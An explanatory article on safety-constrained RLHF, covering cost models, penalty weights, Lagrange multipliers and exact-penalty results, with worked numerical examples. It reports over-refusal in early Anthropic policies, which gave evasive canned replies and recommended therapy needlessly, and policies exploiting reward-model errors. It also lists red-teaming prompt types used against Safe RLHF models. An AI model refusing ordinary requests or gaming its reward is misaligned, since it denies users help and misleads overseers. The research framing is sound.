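# Harm cost constraints and penalty weights in safety-constrained language model fine-tuning

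## What is a harm cost constraint, and what would make it a hard limit?

A harm cost constraint requires a language model's harm score to stay at or below a chosen threshold during fine-tuning, the further training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. A second model scores each response for harmfulness, and the scores are usually averaged over many responses. Developers make the language model as helpful as they can within that threshold. The approach borrows from constrained optimisation, the mathematics of maximising one quantity while keeping another within bounds. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought it to language models by combining it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chatbots.

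Training subtracts a penalty from the language model's score when the harm cost is high, and a number called the penalty weight sets how much. Nothing in this procedure blocks the model from producing a harmful sentence, so it is not obvious how far the penalty can act as a hard limit.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which responses are better and use them to train a reward model, which scores a response to a given prompt. Last, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, and Lambert now treats it as one part of a longer training sequence, alongside instruction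 tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The resulting reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose rankings were not in the training data about 70% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which labellers agreed with one another.

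Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y on prompt x. Most methods in this family assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which only the gap between two scores matters:

$$P(y^{+} \text{ preferred to } y^{-}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 1 means that people pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes no predictions, so scores learned from comparisons alone have no natural zero. This hardly matters for helpfulness, and InstructGPT's developers shifted the scale so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. It matters a lot for harm, because a threshold has to be measured from a fixed point.

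The language model in training goes by the name of policy, written π, and one can think of it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model as it stood before this stage is the reference policy, π_ref. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where 𝔼 is the average over training prompts and over responses that the policy generates. The second term is the KL penalty. For each response it takes the logarithm of how much likelier the response has become since the reference policy, and it averages this over the policy's own responses. It is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the policy piles probability onto responses that the reference policy rarely gave. The coefficient β sets how much that departure costs.

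Developers add this term because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising hard against it exploits its errors. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic observed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against one while checking them with the other. The two agreed early on, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used in training gave higher scores. A KL penalty limits this kind of over-optimisation but contains no term for harm, so if the reference policy gives dangerous answers, staying near it preserves them.

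### Why harm gets its own score

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example prompt "How to become a serial killer", where a full, well-organised reply follows the instruction better but a refusal is safer. An annotator who must pick one reply as better overall has to weigh help against harm, and people will weigh them differently. Their annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged the two qualities separately.

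Bai and colleagues gathered separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a scorer trained on one kind alone did far worse than chance on the other. Some of their early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. They attribute this to training that over-optimised harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve, since a reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and already scores very well on harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, describes the resulting models as often evasive, with canned replies to sensitive questions. It also reports that their harmlessness ratings fell late in training, which the group suspected was because raters had been told to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones.

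Training one scorer on both kinds of data helps, and it helps large models more. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on the harmlessness data by ten, a 13-million-parameter scorer lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, and a 52-billion-parameter scorer lost 1.5%. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, are more pessimistic. They trained 54 reward models on helpful data, harmless data or both, and the mixed models often did worse than those trained on one kind. In one set of adversarial comparisons, the harmless-only models chose correctly 65% of the time, the helpful-only models 23% and the mixed models 22%, so the harmlessness data appeared to give the mixed models no benefit on that task. But all 54 came from two families of small models, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that larger ones may suffer less.

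I think the decisive reason for using two scores in Safe RLHF is control, which would matter even if a single scorer could learn both lessons.

When a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, the mix of training data fixes the trade-off between them in the reward model. A separate cost model, written c(x, y), lets developers set a limit on harm alone and change it without retraining the scorer. Dai and colleagues also had annotators label each response as safe or unsafe. These labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons between responses cannot do, so that a score above zero means unsafe.

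### The constraint in symbols

With two scorers in hand, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

which is the form that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use. The threshold τ is the highest average cost that the condition allows, and the condition itself is an average-cost limit. Notation varies from paper to paper. Dai and colleagues write the limit as average cost plus d ≤ 0, so that τ = −d and a larger d is stricter. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use the letter d for the threshold itself, and there a larger d is laxer.

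Training algorithms do not handle the "subject to" clause directly. They move it into the objective as a penalty, of which there are two common shapes. Leaving out the KL term, which stays the same in both, they are

$$\text{linear:}\quad \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big) \qquad\qquad \text{rectified:}\quad \mathbb{E}[r] - \mu\,\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big)$$

With a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0, lowering the average cost from −1 to −3 raises the linear objective by 2, even though the policy already met the limit. The rectified objective stays the same. A rectified penalty applies only to cost above the threshold, so it doesn't reward extra caution as a linear penalty does. Pandit and colleagues rectify the average cost, so a response above the threshold adds no penalty as long as the average stays under it.

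The weight can be either a fixed value, μ, that developers choose before training, or a multiplier, λ, that rises during training while the average cost exceeds τ and falls once the average cost drops below τ. Safe RLHF combines a linear penalty with a multiplier, and the method of Pandit and colleagues combines a rectified penalty with a fixed weight.

A linear penalty with a fixed weight is also possible, and Dai and colleagues use one as a baseline, which they call reward shaping. With this penalty, the threshold τ doesn't affect which policy is best, because expanding −μ(𝔼[c] − τ) gives a constant term, μτ, that is the same for every policy. The penalty discourages harm at a steady rate but sets no particular limit on it. The threshold matters only when it is used to adjust a multiplier or to mark the point where a rectified penalty begins.

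### One prompt, three responses

In a small invented example, the policy can give three responses to a single prompt, and the threshold is τ = 0.

| Response | Reward r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −4 |
| Safe, useful answer | 1 | −2 |
| Harmful answer | 3 | +4 |

The two scorers rank the responses in opposite orders, with the safe answer in the middle. A policy trained on reward alone would always give the harmful answer. A policy can also mix the responses, since it is a probability distribution over them. If it refuses with probability a, gives the safe answer with probability b and gives the harmful one with probability h, its average reward is b + 3h and its average cost is −4a − 2b + 4h. The case starts without a KL penalty, so the policy can use any mixture.

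### What "hard limit" can mean

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to robots and other machines classify safety constraints by how strictly they hold. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) distinguishes hard safety, where the constraint is guaranteed to hold, from probabilistic safety, where it holds with some probability, and soft safety, where training only encourages it. Penalties are soft. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) puts methods that penalise dangerous actions at the lowest of its three safety levels, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes soft methods as those that write safety into the objective and leave the agent free to try any action. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) also lists Lagrangian methods, which include Safe RLHF, as soft, and reserves hard constraints for cases such as car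 collisions, where one violation is a catastrophe. Chittepu and colleagues accept that the limit their own method inherits from Safe RLHF is soft.

The label "soft" describes how a method enforces a limit, and a soft method can sometimes produce a policy that respects the limit completely. Some penalties are exact, which means that above a certain finite weight, the best policy under the penalty is also the best policy for the constrained problem. Pandit and colleagues call harmlessness "non-negotiable" under their fixed weight because violations always incur a penalty. But a large enough reward could still outweigh that penalty, so the claim depends on the size of the weight. It also depends on what the limit is supposed to cover, which differs among the three senses in which people use "hard".

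**The trained policy meets the stated limit.** The formula above describes an ideal solution, which a finite training run may not reach. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model satisfies its own constraint. To test this, they set aside some of the prompts and train on the rest under a deliberately tightened limit. They then measure the costs of the candidate model's responses to the held-back prompts and compute a statistical upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the threshold, the procedure returns the model; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". This keeps the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit below a level the user picks in advance, subject to a statistical approximation that improves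 with more test prompts. In the roboticists' terms this is a probabilistic guarantee, and it covers the average cost on prompts like those in the test.

**Every single response meets the limit.** Dai and colleagues first stated the problem as a per-response limit, requiring a cost of at most zero for every prompt and every response the policy generates. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because guaranteeing safety for all potential responses is difficult with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same change for the same reason, and Pandit and colleagues warn that enforcing the limit response by response would make training brittle. A typical language model also assigns some probability to every possible string of words, so "every response the policy can give" literally covers every string. In the table,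 the harmful answer breaks a per-response limit of zero if it has any probability above zero, but whether it breaks the average-cost limit depends on the policy's other responses.

Limiting a cost score does not necessarily limit real harm. The score predicts how annotators would judge a text, and annotators work from instructions that differ. In Safe RLHF, a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 listed categories. Pandit and colleagues label as unsafe any response containing information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's purpose. Keeping the cost below a threshold therefore rules out different texts under the two schemes. Harm also depends on what happens after the model produces the text. Labellers for InstructGPT at first judged whether an output was potentially harmful, but this question was dropped because it required too much speculation about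 how people would use the output. The InstructGPT paper gives the example of toxic text, which does damage in a customer chatbot but may be useful for training a toxicity detector.

A policy can pass a held-out test of its average cost and still give some responses whose cost is far above the threshold. It can also keep every response below the threshold and still do harm, if the cost model scores some harmful responses too low. For example, if the cost model gave the harmful answer in the table a score of −1 instead of +4, a policy that gave that answer every time would satisfy both the average-cost limit and the per-response limit.

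## How does Safe RLHF train its cost model and adjust the multiplier?

In each round of Safe RLHF, annotators label responses from the current language model, and developers train a reward model and a cost model on those labels. They then tune the language model with reinforcement learning, using both models' scores and a multiplier that sets how heavily harm is penalized. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds in 2023 on a model with 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. Later methods have kept much of this procedure.

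### Separate labels for help and harm

For each prompt the language model wrote between three and six different responses, and annotators compared them in pairs. They first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial and property crime
- privacy violations
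- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- unethical but non-violent behaviour, such as lying or cheating
- sexually explicit content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A response is unsafe if it poses a risk in any category. The annotators then ranked the two responses in each pair separately for harmlessness and helpfulness.

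The safe/unsafe labels do not indicate how harmful a response is, so a vulgar joke and a bomb recipe are labeled the same. The harmlessness rankings give some information about severity, but they only compare two responses to the same prompt.

The helpfulness rankings do not account for danger, so a reward model trained on them can give a high score to an answer that complies with a dangerous request. This is why the harmful answer in the invented example has the highest reward of the three. Training therefore has to rely almost entirely on the cost model and the multiplier to discourage such answers.

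Annotators at first found it hard to separate helpfulness from safety, so the researchers wrote a guide for each. A local annotation firm tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answer key. The researchers then inspected at least a tenth of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. Even so, annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Dai and colleagues report that each round took about three weeks of annotation and quality control, against 10 to 20 hours of reinforcement learning.

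### Where the cost scale gets its zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the ordinary Bradley–Terry way. The cost model has to learn a zero point as well as an order. Suppose annotators ranked response a as more harmful than response b. The training loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma(c_a-c_b)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_a c_a)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_b c_b)$$

where c_a and c_b are the two costs, and s is +1 for a response that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs. The ranking term, which contains c_a − c_b, shrinks as the more harmful response gets a higher cost than the other. The classification terms, which contain s, shrink as unsafe responses move above zero and safe ones below it.

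The classification terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons. Each response is compared with a hypothetical response to the same prompt that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The model's probability that an annotator would find a response with cost c more harmful than this borderline one is σ(c − 0) = σ(c). An "unsafe" label is treated as a judgment that the response is more harmful than the borderline one, and a "safe" label as a judgment that it is less harmful. The borderline response needs no text because the formula uses only its cost.

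In the invented example, the harmful answer's cost of +4 corresponds to a 98% chance of an unsafe label, the safe answer's −2 to 12%, and the refusal's −4 to 2%. For the harmful and safe answers as a pair, the ranking term of the loss is 0.002 and the classification terms add up to 0.145. If the cost model had scored both answers 3 points higher, at +7 and +1, the ranking term would still be 0.002, because it depends only on the gap between the two costs. The classification terms would rise to 1.314, almost entirely because the safe answer's cost would be above zero.

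A shared zero also makes it possible to average costs across prompts. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so their rankings don't show whether a reply about tax evasion is worse than a reply about knives. The safety labels provide the common reference point that the average needs.

Dai and colleagues tested each half of the loss separately. When they dropped the classification terms and trained on harmlessness rankings alone, the resulting scores matched annotators' safety labels 55.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the full cost model in the same round, and no threshold separated safe from unsafe responses. When they instead replaced the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. They argue that the rankings give training a direction to improve in. This is plausible, since training a classifier does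 little to separate a mildly unsafe response from a terrible one.

### From every response to an average with a margin

Dai and colleagues call the per-response limit they start from "not straightforward using RL methods", and replace it with an average-cost limit that includes a margin d:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The Safe RLHF paper calls this version a surrogate, and its conference slides call it a relaxed problem. From here on, the method drops the limit on each response's cost, and the training loop deals only with the average cost.

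The margin d is meant to recover some of the lost strictness. The paper presents it as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, and the slides describe it as a way to overshoot the constraint. In the invented example, when d = 0, the highest-reward policy that meets the constraint gives the harmful answer a third of the time and the safe answer otherwise. With d = 2, the best policy always gives the safe answer. With d = 3, it gives the safe answer half the time and refuses the other half, which lowers its average reward from 1 to 0.5.

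A margin can therefore remove the harmful answer, though it makes the policy somewhat less useful. It works here only because the safe answer earns enough reward to compete. If the harmful answer's reward were 5 instead of 3, the best policy with d = 3 would refuse seven times in eight and otherwise give the harmful answer, because the refusals' low cost scores would offset its high one in the average. The margin shifts only the average cost, so the probability of harm also depends on which other answers the policy can give and how the reward and cost models score them.

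### The training loop

Dai and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change those probabilities. The language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, but the reward and cost models score only finished responses. The last token therefore gets the full reward and cost scores, and every earlier token gets 0 for both. PPO then estimates how much each token contributed, separately for reward and for cost.

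The KL penalty, unlike the scores, applies to every token. Let K be its total over a response, before multiplying by β. The 2023 paper splits the penalty evenly, subtracting (β/2)K from the reward and adding (β/2)K to the cost. It combines the two signals by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, and divides the result by 1 + λ. Leaving PPO's limits on step size aside, training then pushes up

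$$\frac{\big(r-\tfrac{\beta}{2}K\big)-\lambda\big(c+\tfrac{\beta}{2}K\big)}{1+\lambda} \;=\; \frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}K$$

The right-hand side shows why Safe RLHF splits the KL penalty between the reward and the cost. The reward contributes one share of K and the cost contributes λ shares, so dividing by 1 + λ keeps the penalty at the same strength for any λ. The division also keeps the size of the policy update from growing with λ, but this limits how strongly a large multiplier can discourage harm.

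The 2024 conference version by Dai and colleagues puts the full βK into both signals, so the constant coefficient on K becomes β instead of β/2. Both versions list β as 0.1, so anyone reproducing the method from the paper has to determine whether the effective coefficient should be 0.05 or 0.1.

In the example, with λ = 1, the combined score (r − λc)/(1 + λ) is 2 for the refusal, 1.5 for the safe answer and −0.5 for the harmful one, so the policy shifts towards refusing. Refusals bring the average cost well below a threshold of 0, and λ starts to fall. Once λ is below 0.5, the safe answer scores higher than the refusal, so training favours the safe answer. Dai and colleagues wanted this behaviour because they worried that a fixed weight would push helpfulness or harmlessness too far at the expense of the other. In the same paper, they report that their adjusted multiplier did better than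 any of seven fixed weights.

### Updating the multiplier

After updating the policy, the algorithm changes λ according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k-\tau)$$

Here α is the multiplier's learning rate, and c̄ is a moving average of the costs the cost model recently assigned to the policy's responses. λ rises when c̄ is above the threshold τ and falls when it is below. Updating ln λ instead of λ keeps λ positive. The factor λ_k on the right comes from the chain rule, because the derivative of the penalty λ(c̄ − τ) with respect to ln λ is also λ(c̄ − τ).

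The settings changed between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold τ (= −d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on imitating instruction data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes through the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The row on instruction data refers to an extra loss term that trains the policy to reproduce example answers during reinforcement learning, which helps it keep its general abilities.

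To see how much the settings matter, suppose the moving average of cost is +2 at the first update, +1 at the second and −1 at the third. These costs are invented, and the arithmetic follows the formula above:

| Average cost c̄ | Round 1: c̄ − τ | Round 1: new λ | Round 3: c̄ − τ | Round 3: new λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.000 | | 1.000 |
| +2 | +2 | 1.020 | +5 | 1.221 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.031 | +4 | 1.485 |
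| −1 | −1 | 1.020 | +2 | 1.672 |

For the first row under round 1, ln λ goes from 0 to 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02, and e^0.02 is 1.020. Under round 3, ln λ goes to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, which gives 1.221. For the same policy and costs, the multiplier stays nearly constant under the round 1 settings and grows by two thirds under the round 3 settings. At the third update, an average cost of −1 lowers λ in round 1, because it is below the threshold of 0, and raises λ in round 3, because it is above the threshold of −3.

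Because of the factor λ_k in the update, a small multiplier changes slowly. With α = 0.01 and costs steadily 2 above the threshold, λ needs about 25 updates to double from 1, but about 250 to double from 0.1. The first-round plot in Safe RLHF covers only about 300 steps. If λ decayed towards zero during a long safe stretch and the policy then began to produce more harm, the penalty could take most of a round to respond.

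The moving average also slows changes in λ, and it hides single failures. If 99 responses have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of +4, the average is −1.94, so λ decreases under the round 1 threshold.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts, which makes improvement easy to see. In each round, they trained new reward and cost models on new labels and used the previous round's policy as the reference policy. The KL penalty therefore limits how far the model can move within a round, but its total drift from Alpaca-7B can keep growing.

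The prompts also changed between rounds. Dai and colleagues took the first round's prompts from public datasets of safety-related and ordinary questions. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model themselves (red-teaming) and added the prompts that worked, 464 in round 2 and 636 in round 3. They sorted the successful attacks into four types. Some prompts asked the model to play a character with hateful views, some asked for the advantages of something harmful, and some hid the request inside formatting instructions or a programming task. The fourth type used no trick. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model refused but explained in its refusal which weapons would suit which situations. The cost model has to give such a response a single score, even though it both refuses and provides harmful information.

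In the first round, annotators marked both responses unsafe in 13,687 of 31,335 pairs, or 44%. By the third, they did so in 1,973 of 33,300, or 6%. The share fell partly because the policy was getting safer and partly because the mix of prompts changed.

The team evaluated the models on its own test set, made up of prompts written for each of the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that it had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Annotators labelled the models' responses as safe or unsafe. The share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the model after round 3.

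Helpfulness also rose. Human annotators and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, compared the models' answers side by side, and the team converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Human judges put Beaver-v3 about 364 points above Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points above it on harmlessness, which on the standard Elo scale means winning roughly 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4 also favored Beaver-v3, by 245 points on helpfulness and 268 on harmlessness.

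These are large improvements, but it is hard to say how much the multiplier contributed, because the team changed the prompts, the labels, both scoring models, the threshold and the reference policy between rounds. The closest thing to a control is the comparison with the seven fixed weights, which the team ran to test whether adjusting the weight during training helps. The team also trained a model with conventional RLHF, using single overall preferences over the first round's responses. That model became notably more helpful but gained much less in harmlessness than under Safe RLHF. This test changed the labels and removed the constraint together, so it cannot show which change mattered.

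To guard against over-optimisation, Safe RLHF compared checkpoints from different points in each run, screened them with the scoring models and a small human evaluation, and put only the promising ones through the full test. It selected checkpoints the same way for the methods it compared against, which keeps the comparisons fair. But because people chose the checkpoint with safety in mind, the constraint is only one of the reasons the 2.45% is low.

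### What 2.45% means for a limit

About one response in 41 was harmful. The evaluation set consists largely of prompts that invite harm, so ordinary use would produce a lower rate. But an attacker who tried a hundred such prompts would get at least one harmful response about 92% of the time, if each prompt had an independent 2.45% chance of drawing one.

The threshold of −3 applies to the average cost model score of responses that the policy samples during training, at a setting that makes its word choices more random than usual. The training procedure did not target a harmful response rate of 2.45%, or any other rate. How often people judge the final model's responses harmful is measured separately from whether the model met the threshold. A user who wanted a rate of 0.1% would have no formula for choosing d, but could tighten the threshold, retrain, and measure the rate again.

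The model does not meet the per-response limit that the paper starts from, which allows no harmful responses, and Dai and colleagues do not claim that it does. In their discussion of limitations, they write that fine-tuning should be accompanied by checks on the user's request before generation and on the model's reply afterward. They also note that their method covers only single exchanges, so it leaves out harm that builds up over a conversation.

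### What later work kept

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the structure of two scorers and one multiplier to models that take images as well as text. It starts from the same per-response cost limit of zero and uses the same min-max objective over the policy and the multiplier. Its cost loss is Dai and colleagues' formula with an added coefficient that weights the safe/unsafe terms relative to the ranking term.

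Annotators who looked at the same image noticed different things in it, and their safe/unsafe labels were inconsistent. Ji and colleagues therefore replaced these with graded labels that divide harmful responses into minor, moderate and severe. The graded labels restore some of the severity information that the 2023 labels leave out.

They also had to keep the multiplier λ between zero and a maximum, which they call a budget bound, because the standard updates could make training collapse in their experiments. In their plots, λ climbs quickly to this maximum while the cost is above the threshold and stays there as the model becomes safer. It then oscillates while the cost is near the threshold and finally declines to zero.

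On the team's own test set, GPT-4o judged the constrained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B safer than the original in 57.9% of comparisons and more helpful in 77.0%. A version trained on safety preferences alone won 95.7% of its safety comparisons. The constrained method gave up much of that safety because it optimizes for helpfulness once the average cost meets the threshold. These win rates compare two models and do not measure how often either one does harm.

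Ji and colleagues also built the kind of check that the 2023 paper had recommended. Their guard model, Beaver-Guard-V, screens prompts and responses, and the main model regenerates any response the guard flags as unsafe. They report that five rounds of filtering and regeneration improved safety by 40.9% on average, compared with 34.2% for constrained training. In its better configuration, the guard wrongly flagged 20% of safe content.

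Work from 2026 still uses the 2023 method as its starting point. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes alternating between policy updates and multiplier updates as standard practice. The multiplier there changes in proportion to the violation and cannot fall below zero, so it lacks Safe RLHF's logarithm and the slow recovery that comes with it. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, keeps the language model's weights frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation.

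*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes a 70-million-parameter model against the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released in 2023, so its measure of harm still depends on the judgements of their 70 annotators. The paper also gives the multiplier a maximum, as Ji and colleagues do. Once the multiplier reaches that maximum, it cannot rise however far the cost exceeds the threshold, and training proceeds as it would under a linear penalty with a fixed weight.

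## How large must a penalty weight be before the limit holds?

For an average-cost limit and a rectified penalty, a single number separates the fixed weights that are large enough to enforce the limit from those that are too small. This number depends on the reward scores, the cost scores, the cost threshold and the KL penalty. It is easiest to find under two generous assumptions, that both scorers are right and that training finds the best policy for its objective.

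### The exact penalty result

*Safe RLHF* and its successors address special cases of a general problem, maximising f(x) while keeping g(x) at or below a limit b. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, gives a textbook result for the case where f is concave (it curves downward or is straight), g is convex (it curves upward or is straight) and at least one point has g(x) strictly below b (Slater's condition).

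Such a problem has an optimal multiplier, λ*. Loosening the limit slightly raises the best achievable value of f by about λ* per unit. A rectified penalty with any weight μ above λ* therefore has exactly the same best points as the constrained problem, so μ does not have to go to infinity.

The proof is short. Let x* be a solution of the constrained problem and let x̄ be any point that breaks the limit. Then

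$$f(\bar x)-\mu\,(g(\bar x)-b)\;<\;f(\bar x)-\lambda^*(g(\bar x)-b)\;\le\;f(x^*)$$

The first step holds because μ is larger than λ* and x̄ is over the limit. The second holds because x* also maximizes the score under the linear penalty with weight λ*, where its penalty is zero. So every point over the limit scores below x*. Points within the limit have no penalty, so the best of them has the highest score overall.

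Language model policies fit these conditions because average reward and average cost are linear in the policy's probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_x p(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Here p(x) is the share of prompt x in the training set. Reward and cost are each a sum of the policy's probabilities multiplied by fixed scores, so both are linear in the policy. For example, an even mixture of two policies has a reward and a cost halfway between theirs. A linear function is both concave and convex, and the KL penalty is convex, so subtracting it from the reward leaves the objective concave. A policy that refuses everything usually satisfies Slater's condition, as long as the cost model scores refusals below the threshold.

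The problem is linear in the probabilities, but training adjusts the weights of a neural network, which is one reason training may not find the policy described here.

### Solving the example

In the invented example, with its threshold of 0 and, for now, no KL penalty, a linear penalty with weight λ gives each response a score of r − λc. The refusal (reward 0, cost −4) scores 4λ, the safe answer (reward 1, cost −2) scores 1 + 2λ, and the harmful answer (reward 3, cost +4) scores 3 − 4λ. The harmful answer scores highest when λ is below 1/3, the safe answer when λ is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the refusal when λ is above 1/2.

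Unlike any of these, the solution to the constrained problem gives the harmful answer one time in three and the safe answer otherwise. Its average cost is (2/3)(−2) + (1/3)(4) = 0 and its average reward is 5/3. The optimal multiplier is 1/3, the weight at which the safe and harmful answers score equally. Loosening the threshold from 0 to 0.6 would let the policy give the harmful answer 43% of the time and raise the average reward by 0.2, which is 1/3 of the increase in the threshold.

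| Weight | Best policy, linear penalty | Best policy, rectified penalty on average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | always harmful (reward 3, cost 4) | always harmful (reward 3, cost 4) |
| 0.4 | always safe and useful (reward 1, cost −2) | 2/3 safe, 1/3 harmful (reward 5/3, cost 0) |
| 1 | always refuse (reward 0, cost −4) | 2/3 safe, 1/3 harmful (reward 5/3, cost 0) |
| 100 | always refuse (reward 0, cost −4) | 2/3 safe, 1/3 harmful (reward 5/3, cost 0) |

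Under the rectified penalty, raising the weight from 0.4 to 100 changes nothing, because the limit already holds at 0.4. That limit allows a harmful answer one time in three. A linear penalty with a weight of 0.4 removes the harmful answer, but only because it keeps rewarding lower costs after the policy has met the limit.

At a weight of exactly 1/3, both penalties fail to single out the constrained optimum. Under the rectified penalty, always answering harmfully has a value of 3 − 4/3 = 5/3, the same as the constrained optimum. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions when the weight is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. The example shows that the weight has to be strictly larger, as *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* requires.

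A finite weight is enough because the rectified penalty has a corner at the threshold. If the penalty were instead μ times the square of the excess cost, allowing an average cost of C in the example would gain C/3 in reward and lose μC². The best policy would then always exceed the limit by 1/(6μ), which is 0.17 for a weight of 1 and 0.017 for a weight of 10. Near the threshold, a squared penalty is almost flat while the reward rises at a steady rate, so a small violation always raises the total. According to the 2022 paper, both squared penalties and logarithmic barriers need a penalty that grows without bound.

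### A weight has no meaning without the scales

The optimal multiplier of 1/3 is specific to this example. If the cost model's scores were all twice as large, with the threshold still at 0, the optimal multiplier would be 1/6. If the harmful answer's reward were 5 instead of 3, the optimal multiplier would be 5/8. A rectified penalty with a weight of 0.5, which was enough before, would then leave the policy always giving the harmful answer. A stricter threshold can also raise the optimal multiplier. At τ = −3, the best policy mixes safe answers with refusals, and the optimal multiplier is 1/2 because lowering the expected cost score by one more unit reduces the expected reward by half a unit.

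Developers do not know λ* in advance, but they can put a ceiling on it if they know one policy that meets the limit comfortably. Since x* maximises the linear penalty at weight λ*, no other policy can score higher there, and rearranging that fact gives

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{\text{best reward under the limit}-\text{reward of the comfortable policy}}{\tau-\text{average cost of the comfortable policy}}$$

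In the example, always refusing has reward 0 and an average cost 4 below the threshold. No policy can earn a reward above 3, so λ* is at most 3/4, and a rectified penalty with any weight above 3/4 is exact. This bound is more than twice the weight needed, but calculating it requires only the range of the reward scores and the average cost of refusing.

### Adding the KL penalty

Real training includes a KL penalty, and this changes the optimum. For one prompt and a linear penalty with weight λ, the objective is

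$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r-\lambda c\big)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

with the probabilities required to add up to 1. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r − λc − β ln(π/π_ref) must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;=\;\frac{e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

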